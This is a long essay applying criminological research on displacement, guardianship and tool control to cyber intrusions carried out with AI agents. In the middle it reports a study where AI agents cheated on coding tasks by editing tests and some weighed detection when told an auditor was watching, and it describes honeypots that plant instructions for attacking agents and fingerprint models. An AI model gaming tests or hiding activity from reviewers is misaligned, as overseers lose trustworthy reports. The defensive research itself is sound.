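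System owners can also use AI agents to find weaknesses cheaply. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI's staff had AI agents attack a test copy of their own research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a route that chained together five independent steps, using less than £150 of tokens. The whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers closed the route, which they thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find.

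The exercise had no comparison group, and AISI knows more about these models than most organisations do. It also began inside the system, so it is weak evidence of how an outsider would get in. It does show that AI agents make it cheaper to inspect a system as well as to attack it. Owners get more from each token because they can give the agent their source code and a network plan, and they don't have to hide. In the Fudan University tests, similar hints doubled the agents' success on web applications. Owners can also close a route to every attacker at once, while an attacker must find a route each time the system changes.

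A system's owner can become safer from novices without finding every flaw. Novices who run the same model tend to find the same weaknesses, so an owner who runs it first can remove many of them. An owner with access to one of the best closed models should also be able to stay ahead of novices who rely on downloadable ones. Owners have to repeat the test whenever a stronger model comes out, and AISI plans to repeat its own.

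The work mainly took up people's time. AISI tried three methods. The simplest was to have a model read the source code and list problems, which produced the most alarming reports and the most false alarms. Some of the supposed flaws were deliberate choices, and the system already guarded against others elsewhere. Only experienced engineers could tell which were real, so this method took the most effort overall, even though it was the easiest to start. Letting an agent attack the running system gave clearer results, because the agent either reached the forbidden data or didn't.

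The PHP Foundation has the same shortage. Its security team worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible reports after 1 July and published 15 real flaws. AI helps to check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair. The accountancy firm with thirty staff could afford £150 in tokens but has nobody to judge the results. It depends for most of its protection on the companies that write and host its software, and on somebody at the firm installing their updates.

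## Do offenders who are blocked go elsewhere?

Keeping an intruder out of one firm does society little good if the intruder breaks into another instead. Critics of situational crime prevention have long raised this objection. In its strong form, it holds that every prevented offence reappears elsewhere because offenders are set on committing a fixed amount of crime, can commit many kinds of it and never run out of targets. This is wrong for physical crime, although some crime does move. Online, however, an AI agent makes its user more versatile and puts many more targets within reach, which brings the last two assumptions closer to the truth.

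### What the reviews found

*Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994) reviewed 55 studies that had looked for displacement. Twenty-two found none, and six of those found a diffusion of benefits. The other 33 found some, usually a limited amount. For example, when New York's buses began to take only exact fares in 1969, bus robberies fell by 98%, but subway robberies, which had been rising by 46% a year, began rising by 92% a year.

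Hesseling wrote in a review that no study reported complete displacement, but that claim seems slightly too strong. On one housing estate in the review, thefts from cars fell from 41 to 5 in the protected area and rose from 47 to 105 at another location. These thefts may have been rising anyway, but the increase was larger than the decrease.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of situational measures. Most evaluations checked for several kinds of movement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, part of a guide for American police, breaks down the results:

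| What might change | Number of checks | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These percentages show how often researchers saw signs of movement but don't measure how much crime moved. In 13 studies with enough data for a comparison, displacement to nearby places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

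The two totals are nearly equal only because of the first row. Without it, displacement turned up in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. That row is the most reassuring, but it applies least well to computer crime because distance matters much less on a network than in a town. Researchers also rarely checked whether offenders had changed their methods, which is an obvious thing for an intruder to do.

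Studies of police work concentrated on small high-crime areas are more encouraging. Of 40 tests that measured crime in the surrounding streets, 29 pointed towards a diffusion of benefits and 11 towards displacement. On average, crime in those streets fell slightly.

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) is the main counter-evidence. It reports an experiment in Bogotá that randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but some of it, especially property crime, seemed to move to streets nearby. The study could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. An intruder who wants a ransom has a sustained motive, so Bogotá's property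 crime is probably a closer comparison than its violent crime.

Interviews with offenders also suggest that more committed offenders are more likely to go elsewhere. Hesseling describes a study of 128 jailed burglars, about half of whom remembered having to abandon a burglary. Of these, 43% went elsewhere and 41% gave up, at least for a while. In a Dutch study, 72% of burglars who failed to get into one house chose another. Hesseling cautions that people in prison for burglary are more committed than most offenders, so these figures probably overstate how many would move.

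### Measuring how much crime moves

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a standard measure called the weighted displacement quotient. It needs crime counts from before and after a measure in three areas: the treated area, a buffer zone to which crime might plausibly move, and a control area that the measure can't affect. If T, B and C are the counts in the treated, buffer and control areas, then

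WDQ = (B_after/C_after − B_before/C_before) ÷ (T_after/C_after − T_before/C_before)

Suppose a council fits new locks on one estate, and burglaries change as follows.

| Area | Before | After | Expected after, from the control trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated estate | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Buffer zone | 100 | 108 | 90 |
| Control area | 400 | 360 | 360 |

Burglaries fell 10% in the control area, so the treated estate would probably have had 180 without the locks. It had 120, a reduction of 60. The buffer zone had 108, which is 18 more than expected. The quotient is 0.05 ÷ −0.167, or −0.3, so displacement offset 30% of the reduction, leaving a net reduction of 42 burglaries. Without a control area, the locks would seem to have prevented 80 burglaries on the estate and moved only 8 to the buffer zone.

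A quotient above zero indicates diffusion. Between 0 and −1, displacement cancelled part of the gain, and below −1 it outweighed the gain. The number means little unless crime fell in the treated area, because otherwise the measure gave offenders no reason to move. It also doesn't show how much of the change could be due to chance. Wheeler (2018) explains in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* that the quotient can't have a confidence interval, and offers a statistic based on differences that can have one. In the example, chance alone could easily produce 18 extra burglaries in the buffer zone.

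Choosing the buffer zone is harder than doing the arithmetic. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises choosing a zone that offenders have a reason to go to and that is neither too large nor too small. In a very large zone, displaced crime is hard to distinguish from the other crime there.

For an attacker who scans the whole internet, the buffer zone is every other machine with a weakness the attacker can use. If 60 blocked break-ins moved to 100,000 other organisations, each would face an extra risk of 0.06%, which is too small for any survey to detect. Researchers would also have no control group that the attacker couldn't reach. Finding no displacement of computer crime is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than finding no displacement between two estates.

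### Why blocked offenders often stay put

Most offenders commit crimes near places they already know, such as their homes, their jobs and their friends' houses. In an unfamiliar area they don't know who is watching or how to get away, so displacement becomes less likely with distance. Scouting a new area also takes time, which some offenders don't have. Offenders are also limited by the methods they know. People learn how to commit crimes from friends and by experience, and someone who can steal from shops may have no idea how to forge a cheque. Hesseling concluded that offenders tend to make whichever move takes the least effort, changing their hours, target or neighbourhood more readily than their method or type of crime.

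Many offenders are also only mildly interested in committing the crime. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket improves its security is unlikely to travel across town to steal the same items. Matthews, a criminologist whose work Hesseling reviews, found that intensive policing and road closures almost ended street prostitution in Finsbury Park in London, with little sign that it moved. Many of the women had travelled in by train for the day and weren't committed to the work. In another part of London, where the women were more committed, the trade did move.

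Ife and colleagues argue that moving a criminal operation online is effectively free, but this is true for only some of these obstacles.

| What keeps a blocked offender from moving | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Other places are unfamiliar | Mostly gone, because the agent can scan and explore systems its user has never heard of |
| Travel and scouting take time | Reduced to a bill for tokens |
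| Known methods don't work elsewhere | Weaker, because the agent knows many methods, up to the limits of its model |
| The offender loses interest | Weaker, because the agent carries on until it finishes, runs out of budget or is told to stop |
| New suppliers, buyers or partners are hard to find and trust | Still there, because a person usually has to do this |

The most important change may be that an agent keeps trying new targets after its user loses interest, unless the user stops it. By contrast, a bored burglar goes home after the first locked door, because trying a second means making another decision and walking further. Some users will stop the agent when they see the bill or a list of failures, but by then it may have tried several hundred firms.

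### What happened when police closed online services

Booter services, which knock websites offline for a fee, provide some of the best data on displacement online. Most of their customers have little technical skill. In December 2018 police seized the addresses of 15 of these services. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of them was drawing substantial traffic at a new address within three days. Somebody had registered that address in June and left it unused until the seizure.

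A larger operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies it by combining four sets of attack records with traffic to the seized sites, which police had redirected to a page the researchers ran.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, including 9 seized in December |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
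| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer for about six weeks | No clear effect |

The services that returned after the first seizures drew 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had, even though most used nearly the same name. Yet the total number of attacks recovered, and Vu and colleagues suggest that new services took over some of the business or that customers changed their methods. The two largest services had escaped both rounds of seizures and grew no faster than before, so the recovery came from many smaller sellers. Counting only visits to the returning services would therefore greatly overstate the drop in crime.

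A 20–40% drop in attacks over six weeks prevents about one to two and a half weeks' worth of attacks. Even that estimate may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sets of records show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. But the delay was still a benefit, and a study that compared only the years before and after would miss it.

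The difference between the two rounds of seizures fits what criminologists have found about street crime. The first round seems to have driven out the less committed operators. Two of those who left advertised their source code for sale or looked for freelance work. Those who remained were better prepared, and in May every seized service returned. Some had also moved their registrations outside American jurisdiction. In December, 43 of the 49 seized addresses were registered in the United States, compared with 9 of 13 in May.

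Customers had a harder time moving than operators did. Of 653,107 internet addresses that visited the seized sites, 75% visited only one. Some of those visitors may have gone straight to a service that police hadn't seized, which the researchers couldn't observe, so the 75% may include people who didn't give up. But some customers probably knew of only one seller, and finding another had become harder after a popular directory closed and search engines removed many of the sites.

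One customer's software was still ordering three-hour attacks from a service months after it had been seized, and apparently nobody had noticed that the attacks weren't happening. An AI agent might have looked for another seller instead. Blocking a service may therefore displace automated attacks that it would previously have stopped.

Police have also used displacement. Before the first seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booter services for displaced customers to find. The sites received 7,001 visits in about two months, and people who registered saw a warning. Interest faded after about a week. In 2017 police closed AlphaBay, a large dark-web market (an online market reached through software that hides its users' locations). Many of its users easily moved to another market, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were running and monitoring it.

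Payment cards show how fraud can change method instead. A chip makes a copied card difficult to use at a shop till, but it doesn't protect online purchases, where a thief only needs the card's details. After British banks adopted chip cards in the mid-2000s, fraud with lost and stolen cards fell while fraud on internet and telephone purchases rose. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened without the chips. The new method was also easier for many thieves because it didn't require a physical card.

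### Moving to another victim

Whether blocking an attack on one firm puts another at risk depends on how much the attacker can do in a week. In the imaginary town of 50 careless and 50 careful firms, a person had time to break into only eight careless firms a week, while twenty AI agents could get into all 100. If ten careless firms close every route in, the person breaks into eight of the other 40 instead, so displacement is complete.

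An attacker with the agents still breaks into the other 90 firms, but this isn't displacement, because the attacker would have broken into them anyway. The agents would have time for all 90 even if they spent 39 hours on each of the ten closed firms before giving up. Agents make moving easier by reducing the effort required, but an attacker with enough capacity has no new victims left to move to.

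Real attackers choose from far more than 100 firms, so most will still run out of money before they run out of targets. If one firm blocks them, they can spend the tokens they would have used there on the next. Displacement should shrink only as tokens get cheaper or more attackers target the same firms.

Displacement could also return at the payment stage. Suppose an attacker can break into 100 firms but has time to collect ransoms from only eight a week. Securing ten of the firms prevents ten break-ins but may not prevent any ransoms, because the attacker can choose eight from the remaining 90.

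The usual advice to be a harder target than one's neighbour worked for banks because robbers had time for only a few of them. Hesseling reports that robbers in Switzerland moved from better-protected branches to less protected ones, and that an Australian branch was more likely to be attacked when more of its nearby competitors had guards. In each case the protected branch gained at least partly at its neighbour's expense. If an attacker can try every firm in town, being a somewhat harder target than the neighbour mostly determines which of them the attacker tries first.

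A firm that closes a route benefits whether or not the attackers go elsewhere. If attackers are short of capacity, they move on to another target; otherwise the break-in doesn't happen at all, which is better for everyone else. This gives governments and insurers a reason to prefer measures that close routes over measures that only make a firm a slower target than others.

### Changing method

An attacker who can't use a stolen password may try to trick its owner into approving the login, copy a session token or look for an unpatched flaw. Burglars seldom changed methods, partly because it meant learning something new, and 22% of the checks that looked for such a change found one. A novice who had bought a tool for one flaw also had to learn something new to switch. An agent that can use several methods removes much of that difficulty, so low-skill attackers who use one should change methods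 more often than burglars did.

Offenders who switch to a new method may still succeed less often. After London post offices installed security screens, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Some robbers began threatening staff with guns through the screen, but those attempts failed more often. Multi-factor authentication may have a similar effect on intruders, because tricking someone into approving a login requires that person to make a mistake, while a leaked password works by itself. A firm judging such a measure should count successful break-ins by every method, not only the one it blocked.

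### Moving within one organisation

Hesseling describes Dutch housing estates where locking the main entrance pushed burglars into the cellar storerooms, and locking the storerooms pushed them back to the entrance. When both were locked, two offenders turned to the car parks nearby, and residents continued to lose property.

The same thing can happen inside a company. An intruder who can't open the main file server may look for a backup copy, an old test machine or an employee's laptop. This is probably the easiest kind of move for the agent, since it is already inside the network and can use what it has learned there. An old test machine often has weaker defences than the main server, which may not be true of a neighbouring firm. The move can also be the worst for the company, which bears the loss wherever the files came from.

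A company can measure displacement between its own systems better than displacement to other firms, because it can see all its own systems. It could use a newly protected file server as the treated area and other machines holding similar data, such as a backup system, as the buffer zone. The formulas in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* apply to any form of displacement. Counts of successful break-ins at a single company will usually be too small for a useful quotient, but attempted logins may be numerous enough. A drop in attempts on the file server while attempts on the backup system rise would be a warning sign of displacement.

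### When displaced crime does less harm

Prevention can be worthwhile even if displacement is complete, as long as the new crimes are less serious. Some armed robbers interviewed in prison had moved to fraud because it was less dangerous, though it sometimes paid less. But displacement can also lead to more serious crimes. After German banks improved their security, some robbers turned to drugstores and used more violence, perhaps because the owners were more likely to resist.

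When blocked attackers move to other computer systems, the harm could fall or rise. If a hospital's defences push an attacker towards a shop's public website, the harm will usually be smaller. But large companies can afford better security than small clinics, so attackers they block may turn to victims who are less able to recover. The damage might then grow even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

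Measures that cover everyone reduce the risk of displacement. Most of the studies in which Hesseling found no displacement involved prevention across a whole neighbourhood, city or country. Steering locks worked better in West Germany, where every car had to have one, than in Britain, where only new cars did. Online, a software maker or hosting company can sometimes protect all its customers at once, including those who would never have installed a fix themselves. The large web hosts that repaired PHP before the public announcement did this, so attackers blocked at one customer's site would have been blocked at the host's other sites too.

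## Does being watched stop an attacker who sends an AI agent?

The web hosts that repaired PHP early protected their customers without ever seeing an attacker. Guardians, by contrast, have to notice the offender or be noticed by them. A resident at a window deters a burglar who sees them and expects to get caught. A resident who spots the burglar and calls the police interrupts the burglary, whatever the burglar expected. Deterrence depends on a person's expectations, and someone who sends an AI agent into a network isn't there to see who is watching. Defenders can still interrupt the attack if the agent leaves traces and somebody acts on them in time.

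### Residents, cameras and street lights

People at home don't always watch their street or act on what they see. For *Guardians on Guardianship*, Reynald (2010) interviewed 255 residents of 13 neighbourhoods in and around The Hague. Fifteen per cent said they paid no attention to what happened on their street. Of the other 217, 9% said they would ignore something suspicious and 11% would keep watching but do nothing. Another 41% would call the police or another authority, 16% would step in themselves, and 23% would do one or the other depending on how serious it looked. About two-thirds of the whole sample said they would act.

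The true share of residents who watch and intervene is probably lower, because interviews tend to find more of them than direct observation of streets does. Those who would act often mentioned a feeling of responsibility or a background in security work, and many people weighed the risk to themselves. The share who didn't watch was twice as high in high-crime neighbourhoods as in low-crime ones. Interviews can't show whether inattention leads to more crime or crime makes people keep to themselves.

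In one experiment, seeing a resident outside made burglars think they were more likely to be caught but barely changed their stated willingness to burgle. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*, van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2020) asked 181 prisoners in the Netherlands to scout a virtual neighbourhood for a burglary. Some met nobody, and others met a man on the phone in his front garden who ignored them, watched them, or asked whether he could help. Prisoners who met the man rated the neighbourhood as less attractive and the risk of getting caught as higher, each by about half a point on a five-point scale. Whether he watched or spoke made no detectable difference. The prisoners' stated willingness to burgle the neighbourhood was almost the same with him (2.81) as without him (2.77).

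Research suggests that cameras prevent more crime when someone is watching them. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found a modest fall in crime, largest in car parks. Schemes whose staff actively monitored the cameras did better than passive ones. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a later review of 76 studies found the biggest reductions where security staff ran the cameras. Cameras may therefore do more than frighten people, since otherwise an unwatched camera should work nearly as well as a watched one. But monitored schemes may have other advantages, and Piza and colleagues also found larger effects where cameras were combined with other measures.

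Studies of street lighting give better evidence for deterrence. In 2016, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues studied temporary lights that New York had allocated at random among its public housing developments. Results for America, which catalogues evidence on public policy, reports that outdoor crime at night fell by 59% in the areas with new lights. The fall was at least 36% after allowing for crime that may have moved to nearby streets. Only about 11% of the serious crimes in these developments happen outdoors at night, so NBER's *Bright Lights, Fewer Serious Crimes in New York City Projects* puts the overall reduction at about 4%. Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues (2022) followed the developments for three years and found that the effect lasted without an increase in arrests. If the lights had worked mainly by helping police catch people, arrests should have risen, at least at first.

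Lights and a man in a garden affect someone who is physically there and could be recognised. Someone using an AI agent is not physically there, so the findings on monitored cameras are probably a better guide to computer security than those on lighting.

### Warnings shown to human intruders

Surveys of victims have given little support to the idea that software acts as a guardian. Leukfeldt and Yar found that technical protection such as antivirus software made almost no difference to who became a victim of cybercrime. The biases that can make careful firms look worse may also affect these surveys, which usually ask whether the software was installed, not whether anyone acted on its alerts.

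Experiments with honeypots, which are decoy computers connected to the internet, avoid these problems. Researchers let an intruder in after a certain number of password guesses and show a warning on some of the computers, chosen at random. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, used a long legal notice that threatened penalties and said that the system was monitored. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, used the same notice. Wilson and colleagues (2015) tried a shorter notice saying that the system was under continuous surveillance. In a trial at a Chinese university, Fisher, Maimon and Berenblum (2021) told intruders that an administrator looked after the computer. The results below come from CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue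 of evaluated programmes.

| Trial | Decoys that intruders entered | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues | 86 | Legal threat | Shorter visits, but no fewer of them, and no more intruders left at once |
| Testa and colleagues | 502 | Legal threat | No significant change in exploring the system or altering file permissions |
| Wilson and colleagues | 660 | Surveillance notice | No significant change in commands entered or return visits |
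| Fisher and colleagues | 40 in the two groups compared | An administrator looks after this computer | Fewer commands, fewer simultaneous sessions and fewer return visits |

Maimon and colleagues' second experiment used 502 computers, apparently the same ones that Testa and colleagues analysed, so the trials are not all independent. CrimeSolutions rates threats of punishment and surveillance as ineffective. Shorter visits are a benefit if the intruder has less time to do damage, but an intruder who expects to be watched may work faster. Testa and colleagues found that the warning made commands less likely from intruders with ordinary accounts, but not from those with administrator rights, who made up three-quarters of the recorded visits and could do the most harm.

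The message about an administrator seems to have worked better. Intruders who saw it entered about 1.1 commands per internet address, compared with 1.7 in the control group, a reduction of about a third. An administrator might remove the intruder the same day, while a court case in another country is a distant threat. This also fits the burglars' reaction to a man in a garden. CrimeSolutions rates the measure as promising based on this one trial. The trial tested four kinds of message on three outcomes, so it had twelve chances to produce a positive result by luck.

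Some of the warnings may never have been read by a person. In the trial by Wilson and colleagues, intruders entered commands in only 1,318 of 2,942 visits. Many of the other visits may have come from programs that were only checking whether a password worked. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a later experiment in which most attackers responded in under 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read a message and type a reply. If automated programs were as common a decade earlier, the old trials are weaker evidence of how threats affect people than they seem.

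The prediction that cues based on fear will weaken when an agent meets them is probably right, but their effect was small to begin with. Warnings that threaten punishment barely changed what intruders did even when most of the possible readers were people.

### When an agent reads the warning

An ordinary script ignores a warning banner, whereas an AI agent reads it. Although the agent has no fear of arrest, the warning might still change its behaviour because language models learn from text written by people.

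The closest experiment is about cheating on programming tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI agents 20 small tasks, each with a test that contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, either by editing the test or by writing code that satisfied it instead of the instructions. In half the runs, a note said that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The researchers preregistered their plan for five models and added two more later. Two of the first five, both Claude models, never cheated, so the note could not reduce their cheating. The others responded very differently to the note.

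| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

Across the five planned models, the note cut the odds of cheating by about 40%, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.093). Including the two later models makes the effect much larger and clearer, mostly because of Kimi K3, but Ozer and Nti treat that analysis as exploratory. A cue that works on Kimi but not on Gemini or Qwen is a poor defence, because a firm can't choose which model attacks it.

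The note also made some agents consider detection more often without making them behave better. DeepSeek considered the chance of detection in 18% of the runs in which it cheated without the note, and in 53% with it. For Qwen, the figures were 17% and 62%. In one run, Qwen reasoned that an auditor would understand why it had changed the test. If an intruder's agent reacted the same way, a warning might lead it to hide its activity more carefully and carry on.

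This is indirect evidence about intrusions, mainly because the person who set the agents' task also gave them the auditor's note. An attacker's agent would find a warning on the victim's computer but take its instructions from someone who wanted the break-in. The programming agents also chose to cheat so they could finish an innocent task, whereas breaking in would be the task itself. Nobody could stop the agents in this experiment, so it tested only the effect of announcing a guardian.

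In the same study, adding one sentence, which said that the written instructions took priority over a contradictory test, eliminated cheating in all 280 runs, including those of the models that had ignored the auditor. These agents seemed to respond more to a clear rule than to the threat of review. A banner might therefore work better if it told an agent plainly that it has no permission to be there, which could lead a cautious model to stop. This would be a way of removing excuses. Its effect would depend on how the AI company had trained the model, and it would fail if the attacker had prepared the agent for such notices. Ozer and Nti didn't test such a banner, but it would be easy to add.

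### How quickly somebody has to notice

Defenders can interrupt an intrusion however the attacker or the agent feels about being watched, but they have to act before it finishes. In the AI-assisted campaign described earlier, successful intrusions typically took about 23 hours. Suppose an agent gets into the accountancy firm's network at six in the evening and nobody looks at the alerts until nine the next morning. If intrusions finish at a constant rate and take 23 hours on average, the agent has a 48% chance of finishing before anyone looks. If it gets in on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, the chance is 94%. An agent that works twice as fast would have a 73% chance of finishing overnight.

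By the formula for removal before success, the firm would have to remove intruders within about two and a half hours on average to keep the agent's chance of success down to 10%, which is hard for thirty people with no security staff. Most of the residents of The Hague who noticed something would pass it on to somebody else, but a firm's alerts are useless if there is nobody to pass them to. A small firm therefore needs either an outside company that watches at night or software that acts without waiting for a person.

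Software can act fast if it has a reliable sign that something is wrong. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a decoy login page to a system that cuts off whoever uses it. In one test on a cloud server, the attacker already held a valid key to the protected records, so only detection could stop it. The system refused the attacker's request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. That is a single measurement in a small laboratory, but even a delay a thousand times longer would be about five minutes.

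### Decoys on the agent's path

The decoy login works because legitimate users have no reason to touch it. A canary credential, a fake password or key that sets off an alarm when somebody uses it, works for the same reason. Ghifiardi tested whether AI agents would take such bait and whether it would protect anything. The target was a mock service that held invented records and exposed a real key on a page meant for developers.

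When Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service and left the real key exposed, the agent never touched the decoys. It found the key and copied the records in six requests, which took about a minute. An agent with a working route has no reason to explore. Ghifiardi tested each of the two kinds of decoy only once, so this is just an example of how a decoy can fail.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model under three conditions.

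| Condition | Agent copied the records | System cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key replaced with a canary | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the route accounted for all the measured prevention, which supports the second of the six predictions. The canary added detection, because 19 of the 20 agents used the fake key and lost access. With 20 sessions, the true success rate against either defence could still be as high as about 16%.

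The experiment probably understates the value of detection, because it gave agents very little chance to keep trying. Each session allowed eight requests and 90 seconds, and the instructions listed the routes to try. A real agent that finds one page missing may spend the next 20 hours looking for another way in. Cutting it off at the first attempt would end that search, which removing the page alone might not. On the other hand, the models were small, and a stronger one might examine a key more carefully before using it.

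Ghifiardi also had groups of agents attack the service, and each agent had its own identity. In one group, three of the five attacking agents used the bait and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it. Their 58 later requests all failed, but the other agents kept their access. An attacker who runs twenty copies may therefore lose only the copies that use the bait. The attacking agents never copied any records, but they had been trying the wrong address, so this can't be credited to the defence.

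In another group, a legitimate agent with the correct key in its instructions found the fake key, chose it instead, and was cut off. Decoys can therefore catch legitimate agents as well as intruders. If a company's own agents start 1,000 sessions a day and one session in 1,000 uses a decoy, the company gets 365 false alarms a year, perhaps for one real intrusion. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block. But an agent can wait 15 minutes without using any tokens, so the company has to use that time to find out who set off the alarm and, if it was an intruder, close the route.

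### Recognising the agent

Some honeypots are designed to detect attacks by AI agents. The 2024 honeypot planted hidden instructions that a language model might obey but a person or an ordinary script would not. It also measured response times. Test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, much faster than people, but most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also replied within that time. Response time can therefore distinguish machines from people, but not AI agents from simple scripts. Planted instructions have also become less reliable as developers train models to resist them.

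*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the model behind an agent by making the agent write something to get what it wants, without using hidden instructions. One decoy offers fake credentials for deploying software, but the agent must first name its model and explain its requests in writing. Models have recognisable habits of wording and organisation. With 15 candidate models, the method identified the right one about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. It also identified which of four programs was running the model in 92% of tests. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the model.

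A firm that knows which model is attacking also knows which one to run on its own systems. However, the method can only recognise models from a known set, so it may mislabel a new or modified one. It also doesn't identify the person using the model.

Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking agent identified 97% of honeypots built with free, publicly available software when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% when they didn't. A novice is unlikely to know these clues, but the developer of a ready-made tool can include them for every buyer. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites other research in which agents said they had recognised traps but kept acting on them.

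### Wasting the attacker's time

A defender can also let the agent continue where it can do no harm. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) proposes hiding real assets, planting false ones and setting traps that exploit the biases and limited memory of language models. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a system that prepares decoys from an application's source code before the application goes online. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy, including any attack that would have worked on the real application.

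Diverting an intruder's agent into a convincing copy of the system has an advantage over cutting off its access, because the agent then has no reason to look for another way in. The system still has to recognise the attacker before the damage is done, and if it diverts a real customer by mistake, their orders could go into a copy that nobody reads.

The cost of tokens wasted in a decoy is unlikely to trouble the attacker much. At the $2 an hour used earlier, an agent that spends a whole day in a decoy costs its user $48. A defender who uses a language model to invent the decoy's replies also pays for tokens. Decoys prepared in advance avoid most of that expense, but an agent may run out of things to explore in them sooner.

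Fake results could cost the attacker more because they waste a person's time. If an agent copies invented client files and reports success, its user may spend five hours trying to sell them or threatening a firm that knows they are worthless. At $20 an hour, that is $100 of labour, more than the agent costs to run for two days. A skilled thief might notice that the files look wrong, but a novice who relied on the agent to break in may also rely on it to judge what it found.

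## Can attackers be denied the AI tools?

A firm's own defences matter only once an agent has arrived, but the companies that supply agents can act sooner by refusing to serve people who use them for break-ins. This is controlling tools, the technique in the grid of 25 that includes limits on spray-paint sales. An AI company's model normally runs on computers it controls, and every request passes through them, so the company is a place manager as well as a seller. It is therefore better placed than a paint shop, which doesn't find out what its customers do with a can.

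Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Those developers know little about their users, unlike a developer that keeps its model to itself.

### Getting place managers to act

Place managers often don't prevent crime when they could. *Super Controllers* (Sampson and Eck, 2008), a talk for police officers, lists what the owner of an apartment block can do about drug dealing, including checking references, writing rules into the lease and evicting tenants. Some owners do none of these things because they cost money or because they think it is the police's job.

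Sampson, Eck and Dunham (2010), in *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention*, explain such failures by looking at the people and institutions that set the manager's incentives, which they call super controllers. An insurer can raise the premiums of a landlord whose tenants deal drugs. In Oakland, a police officer sued the head office of the Motel 6 chain to make a local motel act against drugs and prostitution. Super controllers affect the offender or the target only indirectly, through whoever is supposed to be in control. Sampson and colleagues list ten types, including courts, regulators, insurers and the media. The idea comes from police experience, and they admit they have no data on how often super controllers succeed.

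An AI company's terms of use, identity checks and account bans are close equivalents of the landlord's tools. Like a landlord, the company has mixed motives, because the attacker is a paying customer and someone else suffers the break-in. Regulators, courts, large customers and the cloud companies that rent it computers could push it to do more. With an open-weight model, they have to do this before the release, because the developer can't cut off access afterwards.

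### The cold-medicine laws

American controls on methamphetamine ingredients are the best-measured attempt to reduce a crime by cutting off what offenders need. In 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers thought to provide more than half of the ingredients that illegal producers used. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects of the shutdown in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
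|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for treatment | Fell 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. The intervention prevented a good deal of harm for about a year, but producers found other supplies.

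A decade later, governments targeted small home laboratories that used cold medicine from ordinary shops. Many states restricted sales of pseudoephedrine, the ingredient the laboratories needed, and a federal law of March 2006 did so nationally. Shops had to keep the medicine behind the counter, limit how much each customer bought in a month, ask for photo identification and keep records for at least two years.

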